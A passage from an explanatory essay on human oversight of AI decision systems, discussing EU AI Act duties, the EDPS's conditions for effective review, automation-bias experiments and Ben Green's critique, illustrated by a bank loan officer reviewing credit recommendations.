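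*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained these rules. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer may be an employee who uses the system for her work or someone from outside the organisation. Lauber-Rönsberg also asked how to interpret an exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile individuals, so a bank could not claim it for risk scores based on profiling, even if an officer makes the final decision.

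The two articles place duties on the provider and the bank, not on the officer. They would give her a strong argument against a manager who forbade her to reject recommendations, but a weaker one against the twelve-minute target, because neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of cases. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

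An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure whether they change how reviewers work.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

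The EDPS goes into more detail about working conditions, although its guidance is not a legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- *Means to intervene*: the officer can stop or change a decision before the letter goes out.
- *Information*: she can see what she needs to understand and evaluate the recommendation.
- *Agency*: she is free to override the system when appropriate, without fearing the consequences.
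- *Fitting intentions*: she aims to make decisions fair and prevent harm.

More information does not always satisfy the second condition. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that explanations help only under specific conditions, especially when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. An officer with a speed target has little reason to scrutinise it.

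Whether an officer meets the condition about intentions depends on her employer as well as her character. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An officer could therefore have all the power, information and time she needs and still approve discriminatory refusals because she thinks the bank wants them.

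The EDPS therefore places most of the responsibility on organisations. It recommends enough time for review, training that includes examples of system failures, and regular outside audits of how often people override the system and whether they feel able to. After an error, it wants organisations to investigate the alerts, procedures and tools before anyone blames the operator. It accepts that organisations with very large caseloads may check only a sample, but warns that this usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect. To keep reviewers alert, it cites a technique from security screening, in which software occasionally inserts a fictional threat into an X-ray image and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it.

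Skitka tested several similar measures in a second flight experiment. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of training. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. The aid again gave six wrong instructions.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
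| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

Only the training about the errors themselves significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions that participants followed. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person did so, and nothing reduced omission errors. The result supports the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias, but it suggests that simply writing "the officer must check every recommendation" in a job description will achieve little.

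The failure of the second person is relevant to the four-eyes principle, which the EDPS also recommends and which has a second reviewer confirm or challenge an important decision. But the students in a pair watched the same screen, and one of them was also doing multiplication problems. The EDPS suggests that the two reviewers judge the same case independently so that one does not influence the other, and the experiment did not test this arrangement.

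Experiments, mostly with students, have examined accountability pressure, training, prompts to verify and one form of shared monitoring. The argument for letting reviewers override freely is based on episodes like the one in Poland. Waterson and colleagues illustrate decision and responsibility points with example experiments but leave many questions open. Role-level contracts, caseload limits and blame-free investigations are still recommendations, and no comparison shows whether reviewers who have them catch more errors or feel less conflict.

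### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that governments should rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that an official keeps discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

Green argues that these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies also create a false sense of security, because an agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the official who will check it. When the official misses a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described. In a Financial Times remark quoted by Ford School (2025), Green also attributes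 the failures to overseers having tight schedules and many cases to review.

His alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would shift the burden from the reviewer, who has to catch each error, to the agency, which would have to show that reviewers can catch them.

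One could reply to Green that oversight fails because organisations do it badly. The EDPS documents many of the same failures but responds by setting out what reviewers need. In Skitka's study, a short explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, which supports this reply. But the students with the best training still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, which supports Green. Green accepts that better conditions could improve oversight, but expects the improvement to have a limit.

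Johann Laux, whose 2023 proposal the EDPS summarises, comes closer to answering the objection. He accepts that overseers may be biased or mistaken and wants institutions to plan for it, an approach he calls institutionalised distrust. Organisations would have to justify their systems in writing, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and keep each body's mandate narrow. They would also publish tests of how well oversight works, and people affected by a decision could challenge it in court. Much of this resembles Green's own alternative, except that Green would not let an agency rely on human overseers until it had evidence that their oversight works.

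Another reply is that the reviewer need not be the only safeguard. Langer and colleagues say human oversight depends on other ways of reducing risk, and the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and meet standards of accuracy. This weakens the charge that oversight rules excuse bad software, but it does less to protect the reviewer from blame. When a loan goes wrong, the officer's signature will still be easier to find than a flaw in the provider's risk assessment, and the EDPS's warning against scapegoating does not bind her employer.

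Green wrote about governments, but a bank has similar incentives. To check whether his objection applies, the bank could ask whether it would use the software if nobody reviewed the recommendations. If the software is accurate and fair enough for that, the officer's review is an additional protection, and the bank can set her duties to match the time she has. If it is not, the bank is relying on her to catch the errors and should test her with planted errors under her normal time limit, as suggested for the credit-card reviewer. If she misses too many, the bank has to give her more time, fix the software or stop using it.
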